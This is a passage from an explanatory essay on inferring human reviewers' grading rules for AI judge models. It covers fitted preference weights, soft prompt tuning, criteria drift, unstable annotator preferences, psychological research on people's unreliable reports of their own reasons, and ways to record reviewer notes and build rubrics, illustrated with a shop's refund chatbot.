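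To estimate the priorities, Cao and colleagues fitted this formula to each judge's choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b + w_1 d_1 + \dots + w_{87} d_{87})}}.$$

Here $d_k$ records which answer has more of quality $k$, $w_k$ is the weight of that quality, and $b$ is any general preference for one position. The researchers estimated nearly the same weights for a judge from different halves of the data, but the weights differed considerably between judges.

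The same method can adapt a judge to other people's labels. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's comparisons fixed and fitted new weights to the reference labels in each source. Average accuracy on new pairs rose from 66.48 to 71.97 percent, and every judge improved. They also retrained four of the judges. Fitting new weights worked better for all four with 256 labels per source, but retraining worked better for three of them with all the training labels, perhaps because it isn't limited to adding up fixed weights.

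The weights are much less certain than the predictions. For one judge, Qwen3.5-4B, a formula with six qualities reached 68.6 percent accuracy, versus 69.5 percent with all 87, but the two sets of weights had a similarity of 57 on a scale where 100 means they point in the same direction. Giving that judge the six qualities as a written rubric improved its accuracy by three points but moved its estimated weights slightly further from the target. An engineer who read the weights as a reviewer's priorities could be badly misled even though the predictions were good.

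The formula also assumes that each quality has the same weight in every answer from a given source. It can't represent a reviewer who forgives a cold reply or a long one but fails one that is both. It also depends on the model detecting the same qualities in an answer as the reviewer does.

That last condition can matter more than the weights. Pan and colleagues used a dataset in which four people scored each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also chose an overall winner. They predicted a winner only when one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Across 2,707 pairs, predictions from a person's own criterion scores contradicted that person's choice 0.6 percent of the time, compared with 28.8 percent for predictions from the average scores of the other three people. Some people may have adjusted their criterion scores to suit their overall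 choice, which would make the first figure too low. Still, when one person scores an answer higher on every criterion and another person prefers the other answer, no weighting of the first person's scores would predict the second person's choice.

A few labels reveal something about a person's priorities when that person's own scores on each criterion are available. Pan and colleagues took up to four early choices by each of 80 people on pairs where the criteria conflicted, and worked out which weights were consistent with those choices. No weights were consistent for two people. For the other 78, all the consistent weights sometimes predicted the same winner on a new conflicting pair. Among the 106 such pairs where the person had a clear preference, the prediction was wrong 15 percent of the time. That is far better than guessing, but the method required a score on every criterion, which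 ordinary preference datasets don't contain.

### Imitating reviewers without stating a rule

Soft prompt tuning fits the human ratings without producing a readable rule. A language model converts each word or part of a word in its instructions into a list of numbers. Soft prompt tuning places extra lists of numbers in front of these and adjusts them until the model's ratings match the human ones, without changing the rest of the model.

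Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, applied this to chatbot replies in online shopping. Three people had rated each reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. The researchers trained 32 extra lists of numbers for each combination of model and rating type, using four models and 9,615 replies, and tested them on 1,941 other replies. Agreement with the human ratings was higher in all 12 cases than with a short written rubric alone. It was also higher than with the longer guidelines given to the human raters.

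They then removed the written rubric, leaving the model only the learned numbers as a guide to what to rate. Qwen 3.5 9B agreed with people slightly more than before on all three ratings, while Llama 3.1 8B did worse on all of them. So for at least some models, 32 lists of numbers can hold enough of a labelling policy for the model to apply it without a written statement of the policy.

It is unclear what the numbers represent. Some of the original judges had used the scale badly, and Llama had partly reversed it for toxicity, so part of the improvement may come from better use of the scale. The researchers also tested the toxicity prompts on 940 texts from another dataset. Every model improved on its original performance, but agreement was lower than on the shopping replies. Janusko and colleagues conclude that they cannot separate knowledge of the task from use of the scale and the annotators'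 habits. If the shop later decided that replies no longer needed an apology, nobody could find the corresponding numbers and delete them. The team would have to collect labels under the new policy and train again.

### When prediction is enough

For some purposes, a judge can learn the wrong rule and still be accurate enough. Suppose "fail unsupported claims" and "fail cold replies" give different verdicts on 3 of every 100 replies. If the reviewer follows one rule and the judge has learned the other, the judge will be wrong on about 3 replies in 100 for as long as the chatbot produces the same mix. A team that wants a monthly estimate of how many replies fail could reasonably accept that. The team would also need relatively few labels, since Cao and colleagues found, in tests on three of their datasets, that most of the benefit of new weights came from the first 128 to 256 labels.

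The arrangement stops working when the mix changes, as in the earlier example where every reply began to open with an apology. Rewarding the chatbot for pleasing the judge can cause such a change, as can a new chatbot model or a new type of customer question.

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to pick the correct one of two solutions to difficult math problems, then tested them on solutions from stronger, mostly newer models. All three judge models, with each of three training methods, were less accurate on these than on solutions from the weaker models they had learned from. Some of that drop may be because the stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot, so it is fairer to compare judges on the same test solutions. In that comparison, judges trained on the stronger models' solutions did up to 7.6 percentage points better than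 those trained on the weaker models' solutions. Nearly all the judges were also less accurate on new problems than on new solutions to problems they had seen in training.

Every label in this experiment recorded whether a solution reached the known answer, so the rule was never in doubt. The judges still learned something that depended on the examples. Further training on newer solutions brought two of the three judges close to the level of judges trained on those solutions from the start. A program can label new math solutions by checking their answers, but the team has to go back to the reviewer for labels on new refund replies.

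## Whether reviewers know and keep the rule they apply

When we ask a reviewer for reasons as well as labels, we assume that she has a fairly steady rule and can put it into words. Psychologists have collected evidence against both assumptions for decades, and studies of people who grade AI outputs now add to it. Both assumptions are much more doubtful for some kinds of judgment than for others.

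### How grading changes the criteria

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched people write criteria and grade outputs in the same session. Their tool, EvalGen, suggests criteria, writes automatic checks for them and keeps the checks that best match the user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades. Nine practitioners who had built products with language models used it for up to 40 minutes each while thinking aloud. The outputs came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had to pick out up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets, describe each in a sentence and not extract hashtags as entities.

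The participants had to grade outputs to discover the criteria they needed for grading. Shankar and colleagues called the resulting changes criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them, for example, at first failed any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

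That change affects the labels already given. An output that lists "Nike", "Chicago" and "shoes" fails if all the entities must be proper nouns and passes if only most must be. If a reviewer fails it in the morning and passes a similar one in the afternoon, no single rule about proper nouns fits both labels. So besides the earlier problem of too many rules fitting the labels, drift can leave a team with no rule that fits them.

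Labels can also stay consistent after a reviewer's rule has drifted. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not consider bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades, so those two labels reflect a rule the participant had already given up.

Some criteria were not fully worked out when grading began. All the participants had a criterion against hashtags, but one meant that "Nike" should not be extracted from "#Nike" at all, while another only wanted the symbol removed. EvalGen gave both a check that searched for the # character, which matched the second person's grades but not the first's. The first person worked out what the criterion meant only after grading several outputs.

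Shankar and colleagues don't report how many grades the participants changed or would have changed, so the study shows that drift happens but not how much. They doubt that criteria would settle with more time, because participants were adapting them to whatever the model produced, which they compare to teachers revising a grading scheme as common mistakes turn up. The 40-minute sessions were too short to test whether criteria would eventually settle.

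### Drift or a reaction to particular outputs

A later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), separated the criteria people write before they see any output from those they write afterwards. Its participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had been helped by a dietitian or tutor. Each person read three prompts from the relevant field, such as a request for weight-loss advice. For each prompt, they spent about 10 minutes writing criteria, then about 15 minutes reading three AI answers and adding or revising criteria.

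The experts began with professional standards, such as the dietitians' limits on added sugar and minimum amounts of protein. Once they had seen the answers, they paid more attention to presentation. The dietitians' average number of criteria about whether the answer was understandable rose from 0 in the first phase to 4.2 in the second, while their average number about asking the user follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6.

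The drop is weaker evidence of drift than the rise, because in the second phase people recorded only new or revised criteria. A dietitian who had already asked for follow-up questions had no reason to list them again. Even the rise has two possible explanations. The answers may have reminded the dietitians of something they had always cared about, or led them to demand whatever the better answers happened to contain. After reading an answer that opened by saying a product was a poor choice for the user, one expert added the criterion that answers should say so "right away".

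Szymanski and colleagues raise this doubt themselves and compare it to overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples. Their design can't resolve it, because all participants in a field saw the same three answers to each prompt. Comparing the criteria written by two groups of dietitians who saw different answers would show how much the criteria depend on the answers each group saw.

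A new criterion may also be an old rule applied to a new case. One dietitian added a criterion against paleo diets and carb cycling after an answer recommended them. The dietitian also had a criterion against ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting. A general objection to recommending named diets would cover all four.

For a team with stored labels, the practical question is what each change does to the old ones.

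| What the reviewer now says | Effect on her earlier labels |
|---|---|
| "Fail replies that reveal another customer's address", when no earlier reply did so | None |
| "Fail replies that promise a refund date", which she had not been looking for | Some earlier passes may be wrong |
| "One cold sentence is fine if the rest is friendly", when she used to fail such replies | Some earlier fails are wrong |

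Only the last change replaces one rule with another. The team can check for this by mixing some early replies into a later batch, without showing the reviewer the old labels.

One of Shankar's participants thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first, while Szymanski and colleagues want experts to write criteria before they see any output and, if there is money for it, to review outputs afterwards. A team can do both, keep the first version of the criteria, and compare it with the later one to see which criteria the reviewer added only after seeing what the chatbot does.

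### Preferences constructed at the moment of asking

A reviewer's rule can drift only if the reviewer had one to begin with. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often only weakly related. He concluded that many had no opinion on the subject and answered anyway. Such answers are called non-attitudes.

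People may also form a preference while answering, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. The psychologist Amos Tversky pointed to a large body of evidence that logically equivalent ways of asking get systematically different answers. For example, people may choose A over B and then give B the higher rating. If people simply retrieved their preferences from memory, the method of asking should not matter.

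Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that both problems affect the data used to train chatbots. Their evidence includes 44 cases from PRISM, one of the datasets that Clifford and colleagues used. In each case, one person rated an identical exchange more than once and gave scores that differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator gave a chatbot's "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model.

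Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, because the content gave people little basis for a preference. They classified 14 as constructed preferences, where people could reasonably view the answer in two competing ways. The neutral answer about Kanye West, for instance, could seem balanced or evasive. These proportions describe only cases already known to be inconsistent. They also rest on the researchers' reading of the content, since nobody asked the annotators what they were thinking.

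A second test used PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts had the same meaning but different wording. In 281 comparisons of one person's ratings for the two prompts in a pair, the ratings differed by no more than 15 points in 70.8 percent of cases and by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request about maximizing its power output.

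Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a response to surface wording. It might also reflect a rule they hadn't considered, such as judging a request by its apparent purpose, since maximizing power can sound like an engineering goal. Here too, two labels aren't enough to identify the rule, and with only three pairs of prompts, one questionable pair could noticeably change the 16.7 percent.

The less consistent half of annotators also rated prompts as less harmful, by 13.2 points on average. Excluding the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may be arithmetic, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether removing the most inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward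 model.

Their warning applies mainly to judgments about values, harm and appropriateness, and they don't claim that preferences are never real. A person who prefers answer A in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn. Many comparisons also involve a clear difference in quality, and there people probably do have stable views. The reviewer's verdict on an invented refund deadline should therefore be steadier than her verdict on whether a reply is "cold".

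The direct way to check whether a reviewer keeps to the same rule is to have them label some items twice, but researchers rarely do this. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language technology reported such a check. They also interviewed ten researchers with experience of annotation projects, and one said, "Like, check over your own work? I don't know that that's ever been done."

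Repeated labels also show how closely any written rule could match the reviewer. Suppose she has a fixed rule but gives the wrong label with probability $e$, independently each time. Her two labels on an item will then differ with probability

$$d = 2e(1-e).$$

If they differ on 18 percent of items, $e$ is 0.1, so even a perfect statement of her rule would match only about 90 percent of her labels, and one that matches 88 percent would be nearly as good as possible. The pattern of differences also helps distinguish random slips from a change of rule. Random slips go in both directions and occur on all kinds of replies, while a change of rule mostly moves the labels for one kind of reply in one direction.

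### A steady rule for the wrong concept

A reviewer can pass every consistency test while judging something other than what the team wants. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Each may apply their own reading consistently for years.

Harvey and colleagues collected examples from their interviews and from 132 publications on annotation quality. In one project, researchers coded trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, such as references to a woman wanting sex. Lawyers and witnesses interrupt each other constantly, so the team labeled longer passages instead of sentences, expecting this to raise agreement between annotators. A passage with three such references then counted only once. But repetition also mattered to the researchers, since hearing a claim five times affects listeners more than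 hearing it once. The annotators could follow the instructions perfectly and still not record the repetition.

In another project, crowdworkers judged the clarity of websites' terms of service. The researcher had to decide whether to remove the formatting code. Removing it would make the text easier to read but could lose bold type and font sizes that affect how clear the original page is. Anyone who later tried to infer a rule for "clarity" from the stored text and labels might lack a feature that mattered.

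Harvey and colleagues trace annotation problems to five sources: mistakes by the annotator, unclear instructions, items with too little information, personal values, and annotators from the wrong population. The remedy depends on the source. Retraining helps a reviewer who ignored the instructions, but not one whose instructions never defined "cold." The team can't distinguish these cases from the label "cold" alone, but a note such as "I counted this as cold because it has no greeting" can show that the reviewer filled a gap in the instructions.

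### False reports of causes

Even a reviewer with a steady rule may be wrong about what it is. In the classic example, from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), 52 passersby judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly.

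In another study, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him behave warmly and half coldly. Most who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group insisted that their dislike of these features had lowered their opinion of him, but the experiment showed that their low opinion of him had made them dislike the features.

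People also reported being influenced by things that had no detectable effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from a novel in which a baby drowns, with or without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the story's emotional impact, but 86 percent of the students who read the description said it increased the impact.

Other people who heard only a description of such an experiment predicted much the same influences that the participants had reported. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people work out what would plausibly cause their judgments, as an outsider would, rather than observing the actual causes. The answer then feels like a memory. On this account, people are right when the real cause is noticeable and seems a sensible reason, and wrong otherwise.

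The theory predicts that a reviewer's note mentioning an invented deadline is probably right, because an invented deadline is noticeable and is a sensible reason to fail a reply. Position on the screen and length don't sound like good reasons, so notes will seldom mention them even when they affect the label. When Yang and colleagues reversed which legal answer was longer, lawyers' preferences moved a great deal, but few would be likely to write "I chose this memo because it was longer".

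### Reasons for choices people had not made

Nisbett and Wilson compared groups, so they usually couldn't show that a particular person's explanation was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, did so with a card trick. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials, he secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected.

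Participants noticed the switch immediately in 46 of 354 such trials, or 13 percent. The figure rises to at most 26 percent when it includes those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. Participants were no more likely to notice the switch when the faces in a pair looked quite different. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that later interviews had ruled out the possibility that people noticed but were afraid to say so.

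Most participants explained a choice they hadn't made. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as those of real choices. Some participants cited features that only the substituted face had, which could not have been the reason for the original choice. Others gave reasons that still fitted the original face, for example praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the substituted photograph.

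The effect extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) switched samples of jam and tea after people had chosen between them. People detected no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

These experiments suggest that confidence and detail don't make a reviewer's note more likely to be true. They don't establish that most ordinary explanations are invented. Johansson and colleagues mention that only as a radical reading of their results, a true explanation can sound exactly like a false one, and the choices mattered little to the participants. The experiments also suggest a risk in interface design. If a form displayed the wrong reply or label when it asked for a note, many reviewers might justify it without noticing.

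### Stated weights and fitted weights

So far the reported reasons have been single causes. Reviewers may also say how much each criterion counts, and researchers can compare this with their behavior. The method, called policy capturing, has a person judge many cases described by the same criteria and then finds the weights that best reproduce the judgments:

$$\hat{y} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k.$$

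Here $x_1$ to $x_k$ describe the case, $\hat{y}$ is the predicted judgment, and each $b$ is a fitted weight. The person separately states how important each criterion was. This method adds the person's own account to the idea that Cao and colleagues applied to judge models.

*Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing* (Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1971) reviews early research in which judges tended to overstate the weight they gave to minor criteria and understate how much they depended on a few major ones. A reviewer with this habit might name six criteria for good replies even though accuracy alone would predict nearly all her verdicts.

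The gap between the rule people state and the one they apply is not always large. *Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making* found that weights fitted to people's judgments reproduced those judgments best. But when people said they simply added up criteria, predictions from their stated weights correlated highly with predictions from the fitted weights. The match depended strongly on whether people described adding up criteria or a policy in which the importance of one criterion depends on another, like that of the reviewer who fails a reply only if it is both cold and long.

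A reviewer whose stated weights differ from the fitted ones isn't always wrong. Suppose she scores replies out of 10, taking off 6 points for an invented claim and 2 for a missing apology. Only 2 percent of replies contain an invented claim, while half lack an apology, and the two faults occur independently. She would rightly say that accuracy matters more to her than tone. But statisticians often standardize a weight by multiplying it by the criterion's standard deviation, which gives 6 × 0.14 = 0.84 for invented claims and 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 for apologies. By that measure tone ranks first, because it accounts for more of the variation in her scores.

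To avoid this confusion, a team can ask reviewers how many points they deduct for a particular fault instead of how "important" a criterion is. The team also needs cases in which the criteria vary separately, because otherwise any split of the 8 points between the criteria fits equally well.

### What critics and defenders add

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people are wrong in general. They also acknowledged that some participants may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that the hidden influence was often only one of several causes, so the reason a person gave may have been another of them.

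The last point matters in one of their best-known examples. Students who had memorized the pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such word pairs, the cue raised the share of students giving the target answer from 10 to 20 percent, so about half of those who gave it would have done so without the cue. A student who said "Tide is the best-known detergent" and denied any influence from the word pair may well have been right.

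*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively and that their own participants may have said what they thought the experimenter expected. It also disputes the inference that people must be guessing at their own reasons if outsiders guess the same ones. If a person puts on a coat because it is cold, an onlooker will give the same explanation, but that doesn't show that the person had to guess. Other critics reanalyzed a follow-up experiment and found evidence that its participants had some access to their reasons. These critics recommended studying when people have this access instead of arguing over whether they ever do.

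Some evidence from AI evaluation is also more encouraging. In the data that Pan and colleagues used, people almost never chose against their own criterion scores when those scores clearly favored one answer, so the scores were at least consistent with the verdicts.

It also doesn't matter to the shop whether the reviewer observes her reason or infers it. If she deduces from general knowledge that an invented deadline must have bothered her, and this correctly predicts her next hundred verdicts, the note is good enough. But the argument over introspection raises a doubt about how much the team gains by asking her. If she infers her reasons as an outsider would, a colleague could write equally good notes from the replies and her labels.

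### Checking a note against the reviewer's other labels

The psychologists had to run experiments because a single explanation can't be checked on its own. A team with many labels from the same reviewer can check her note against her other verdicts, because the note implies something about them. If she failed the refund reply with the note "no apology", for example, the team can look up how she labeled other short replies.

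| Short replies | Labeled | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, with an apology | 50 | 2 (4%) |
| Accurate, no apology | 40 | 4 (10%) |
| Invented claim, with an apology | 20 | 19 (95%) |
| Invented claim, no apology | 30 | 29 (97%) |

An invented claim affects her verdicts a great deal, but a missing apology makes little difference, and with these numbers the gap between 4 and 10 percent could be chance. Her note may describe something that annoyed her, but that usually isn't why she fails a reply.

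Before it discards the note, the team should look at the four accurate replies that she failed for lacking an apology. If they are the four most recent, she may have changed her rule last week. They could also share something that the table leaves out, such as a customer who had already complained twice. And if she meant "no apology" as one reason among several, rather than as enough to fail a reply by itself, a 10 percent failure rate doesn't contradict the note.

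If the chatbot never produces an accurate reply without an apology, the second row is empty and the team can't use the stored labels to test the note. The team can instead write such a reply for her to judge, or add an apology to the reply she failed and ask her again. If she still fails the reply with the apology added, the missing apology was not necessary for her verdict.

The team can use the same table to test whether the reviewer's notes are worth collecting. A colleague who sees only the replies and labels writes a second set of notes, and the team checks which set better predicts labels that neither set was based on. The reviewer's notes should do better where her standard is unusual. If the colleague's notes do just as well, either both sets reflect common sense or both leave out the same hidden influence.

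Length and screen position need a separate check because neither person is likely to mention them. Showing each pair in both orders reveals the effect of position, and padding a reply without adding anything useful reveals the effect of length. For hidden influences like these, the labels are better evidence than the notes.

### When to write the note

One reason to write notes promptly is that research has found a good deal of forgetting and invention when people describe their thinking after a task. A reviewer who explains Monday's labels on Friday may also have changed her criteria in the meantime. Prompt notes can still be wrong, since Johansson's participants gave their mistaken reasons within moments. But those participants were looking at a face they hadn't chosen, while a reviewer with the right reply in front of her can at least point to the sentence she objects to.

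Writing the reasons before the verdict carries a different risk, because analyzing the reasons may change the verdict. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate five strawberry jams. Some students first analyzed why they liked or disliked each jam. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.11 with the rankings of trained tasters, compared with 0.55 for students who just rated the jams. Analyzing their reasons had apparently led the first group to focus on qualities that were easy to put into words and to base their ratings on them.

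Students who disagree with trained tasters aren't necessarily wrong about what they like, and a refund reply is easier to analyze than the taste of jam. Still, the result means that asking for reasons can change the label they were supposed to explain. Whether that is harmful depends on what the label is for. If a shop wants to know how customers will react to a reply, it needs the reviewer's quick reaction, so she should give her verdict before her reasons. If it wants its refund policy applied correctly, it may prefer the verdict she reaches after checking the reply against the policy, and having her write the reasons first does little harm.

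The safest order is usually to record the label, ask for the note while the reply is still on the screen, and let the reviewer change the label if writing the note changes her mind. The team should keep both the original and the revised label. A reviewer who often changes her label at this point either has an unsettled rule or is labeling too fast.

Even a note written after the label can affect later labels, because a reviewer who has just written "no apology" will be looking for apologies in the next reply. To measure this effect, the team can request notes for a randomly chosen half of the batches and compare the two halves' failure rates. Each note and label also needs a date, so that when a reviewer starts to accept something she used to fail, the team can find the earlier labels she should recheck.

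## Recording reviewers' notes and turning them into a rubric

Besides asking for notes promptly, a team has to decide what form they should take. A reviewer can highlight words, write a few sentences, name one main reason, attach comments to passages or talk through the decision. For the refund reply, the five forms might look like this.

| Form of note | What the reviewer might record | What stays unclear |
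|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words | "within 14 days" | Why these words count against the reply, and whether anything is missing from it |
| Free text | "Slightly helpful. I can't find this deadline in the policy, and the reply is long and cold." | Which fault decided the verdict |
| Main reason | "Invented deadline" | Whether the other faults mattered at all |
| Comment on a passage | On "within 14 days": "Where does this come from?" | How much the objection counted towards the verdict |
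| Spoken account | Several minutes of talk about reading the reply, checking the policy and deciding | Which remarks describe the decision and which justify it afterwards |

### What each form captures

Highlighting has the longest history of the five in this field. *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) used it to teach a program to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. One of the researchers highlighted the phrases that supported the known labels of 1,800 reviews, between eight and nine phrases per review on average. For every highlighted phrase, the researchers made a copy of the review without it and trained the program to be more confident about the original than about the copy. With 1,600 training reviews, the highlights raised accuracy on new reviews from 88.5 to 92.2 percent.

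Three of the four people timed took roughly twice as long to label and highlight a review as to only label it, and the fourth took four and a half times as long. If highlighting doubles the time, 800 reviews with highlights take as long as 1,600 without. The 800 gave an accuracy of 89.3 percent, and the 1,600 gave 88.5 percent. Highlighting only half of the 800 gave 89.2 percent in three-quarters of the time. The test used only 200 reviews, so these differences are too small to rely on, but the time spent highlighting was not wasted.

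In four places in the film reviews, one annotator highlighted a phrase to support a positive label and another highlighted part of the same phrase to support a negative one. One of these phrases began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". Highlighting also works badly for omissions. The shop's reviewer can highlight the invented deadline but can't highlight an apology that the chatbot never wrote.

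Reviewers can use free text to mention something an answer left out. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected written feedback on 81,642 AI answers for NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3*. Annotators wrote two to ten sentences about each answer and had to begin by rating it not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful. This rating lets a later reader tell whether "it goes into great detail" was praise or a complaint. The rest of the note has no fixed structure, so an annotator who lists four faults need not indicate which one lowered the rating.

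Three to five people commented on each answer, and Wang and colleagues kept the three notes whose ratings were closest together. In early feedback, they had found that outlying ratings tended to be mistakes. Their filter probably removes many careless notes, but it compares only the ratings, not the reasons. If four people call an answer perfectly helpful and a fifth has found a false statement in it, the filter discards the most useful note. A team with fewer notes can read the outliers before deleting any.

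In the same project, a separate group edited the answers to address the feedback, but the researchers had not recorded which notes each edit used, so they had a language model guess by comparing the notes with the editors' summaries of their changes. In the early work, editors also commonly followed their own opinions instead of the feedback. A team can avoid such guesswork by recording with each rubric change the identifiers of the notes that prompted it.

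Requiring reviewers to give a main reason makes them decide which reason mattered most. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 experts compare pairs of long research reports written by AI systems. For each choice, the expert wrote a "dominant reason" of one to three sentences. The study encouraged experts to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair, so writing the reason probably added little time.

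Even so, the sample entry in their guidelines contains two reasons: one report answers more of the requested sub-questions, and the other contradicts itself about a timeline. A reader can't tell whether either reason alone would have been enough to decide the verdict. The guidelines also set a fixed order for settling conflicts, with relevance to the question first and coherence last, so some of the reasons may reflect that order more than the expert's own priorities.

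Lv and colleagues used the experts' written reasons only to audit the labels. They trained a model to write rubrics from the preferences alone. Its rubrics picked the preferred report in 65.7 percent of new pairs, compared with 60.8 percent for rubrics GPT-5 wrote without such training. At least three experts reviewed each of the 5,651 pairs, producing about 17,000 written reasons, but nobody has shown whether adding these would have improved the rubrics.

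Comments attached to a passage can be very short, because the passage supplies the context. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) uses 192 comments that one reviewer made on 12 student research proposals. "Citation needed!" means little by itself but is clear next to a claim about what surgeons can do with a particular headset. Such comments leave out the overall verdict. A passage without a comment may be fine, or the reviewer may have tired of making the same objection.

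Spoken accounts are the most detailed form of reviewers' notes and the most expensive to collect. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 32 professional annotators make 4,200 choices between two chatbot answers, judging helpfulness in half and harmlessness in the other half. Annotators could also choose "no preference". Afterwards, each annotator watched a replay of their session and explained aloud how they had understood the conversation, compared the answers and reached a judgment.

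The researchers then gave language models one to eight of a person's past judgments and had the models predict that person's other choices. The table shows average accuracy across four models. Random guessing among the three options would be right a third of the time.

| What the model saw about each past judgment | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Label and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
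| Label and a log of clicks, scrolling and pauses | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| All of these | 46.9% | 51.0% |

The spoken reasons helped a little, and the logs, which took no extra work to collect, made the predictions worse. But a label took just under a minute, and the spoken account added four and a half to five minutes, so the annotator could have given about six plain labels in the time needed for one label with a spoken account. Averaged over all four rows of the table, going from one example to eight raised accuracy by 5.9 points for harmlessness and 2.8 for helpfulness, and almost all of that gain came with the first four examples. A team with only one or two labels from a reviewer may therefore do better to collect more labels first, and ask for spoken reasons once additional labels stop helping.

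Overall, the predictions were not significantly more accurate than always guessing the person's most frequent answer. He and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have partly rationalized their choices in their spoken accounts. A replay can remind a reviewer that she went back to the second answer, but she still has to work out why she did.

### A complete record for the refund reply

One record can combine several of these forms, and the annotation guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* are a good model. Annotators rated each answer on five qualities and ticked boxes for any of twelve faults, including incorrect information, repetition and an unwarranted refusal. They explained each answer's helpfulness rating without mentioning the other answer, then explained separately which of the two they preferred. The form had no place to record whether a fault would have been serious enough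 by itself to decide the verdict. The following record for the refund reply adds a place for this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Fail |
| Decisive fault | Invented claim |
| Evidence | The words "within 14 days"; the refund policy of 3 March has no deadline |
| Other faults noticed | No apology; five paragraphs where two sentences would do |
| Would this fault alone fail a reply? | Invented deadline: yes. No apology: no. Length: no. |
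| Would the lesser faults together fail a reply? | Not sure |
| Rubric version | 4 |
| Reviewer and date | Reviewer B, 12 May, written directly after the label |

The evidence field helps the team tell a factual mistake from a disagreement about the rule. If a colleague finds a 14-day deadline in a newer version of the policy, the team can correct the verdict without reconsidering how serious an invented deadline is.

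The answers about single faults narrow down the rule the most. Suppose the reviewer's "yes" means that any reply with an invented claim fails, whatever its other qualities. Together with her two "no" answers, that leaves four of the 256 possible rules, as many as remained earlier after one note and two extra verdicts. Her "not sure" leaves open the last difficult case, a reply that is accurate, cold and long, but that is better than having her invent an answer. The team can show her such a reply when one turns up, or write one.

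These answers are predictions about replies she has not seen, and people are often wrong about their own reasons. Her notes on replies she passes can help check them. If she passes an accurate reply but notes that it has no apology, her verdict shows that a missing apology is not always enough to fail a reply. Teams that collect notes only on failures miss this evidence. It also helps to have a box for each common fault with the options "present", "absent" and "did not check", because an empty list of other faults might only mean that she stopped reading at the invented deadline.

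The version number becomes useful when the rubric changes. If version 5 makes a missing apology a failure, the team can search for passed replies with that fault and correct their labels without reviewing the whole dataset. Most replies don't need the eight fields, which would be slow to fill in every time. When a failed reply has only one fault, the verdict already shows that the fault is enough to fail it.

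### From comments to criteria

A person can turn a few dozen notes into a rubric by sorting them into groups and describing each group. Yoshida and colleagues automate this for larger collections and test a rubric by whether it can be used to predict what the reviewer will object to.

They divide the documents into three parts, with 60 percent for writing and revising the rubric, 20 percent for choosing the best version and 20 percent for the final test. A language model reads the reviewer's comments on the first part and proposes a list of criteria. Each criterion includes a description of when it applies, the objection to raise, what separates it from similar criteria and some example comments.

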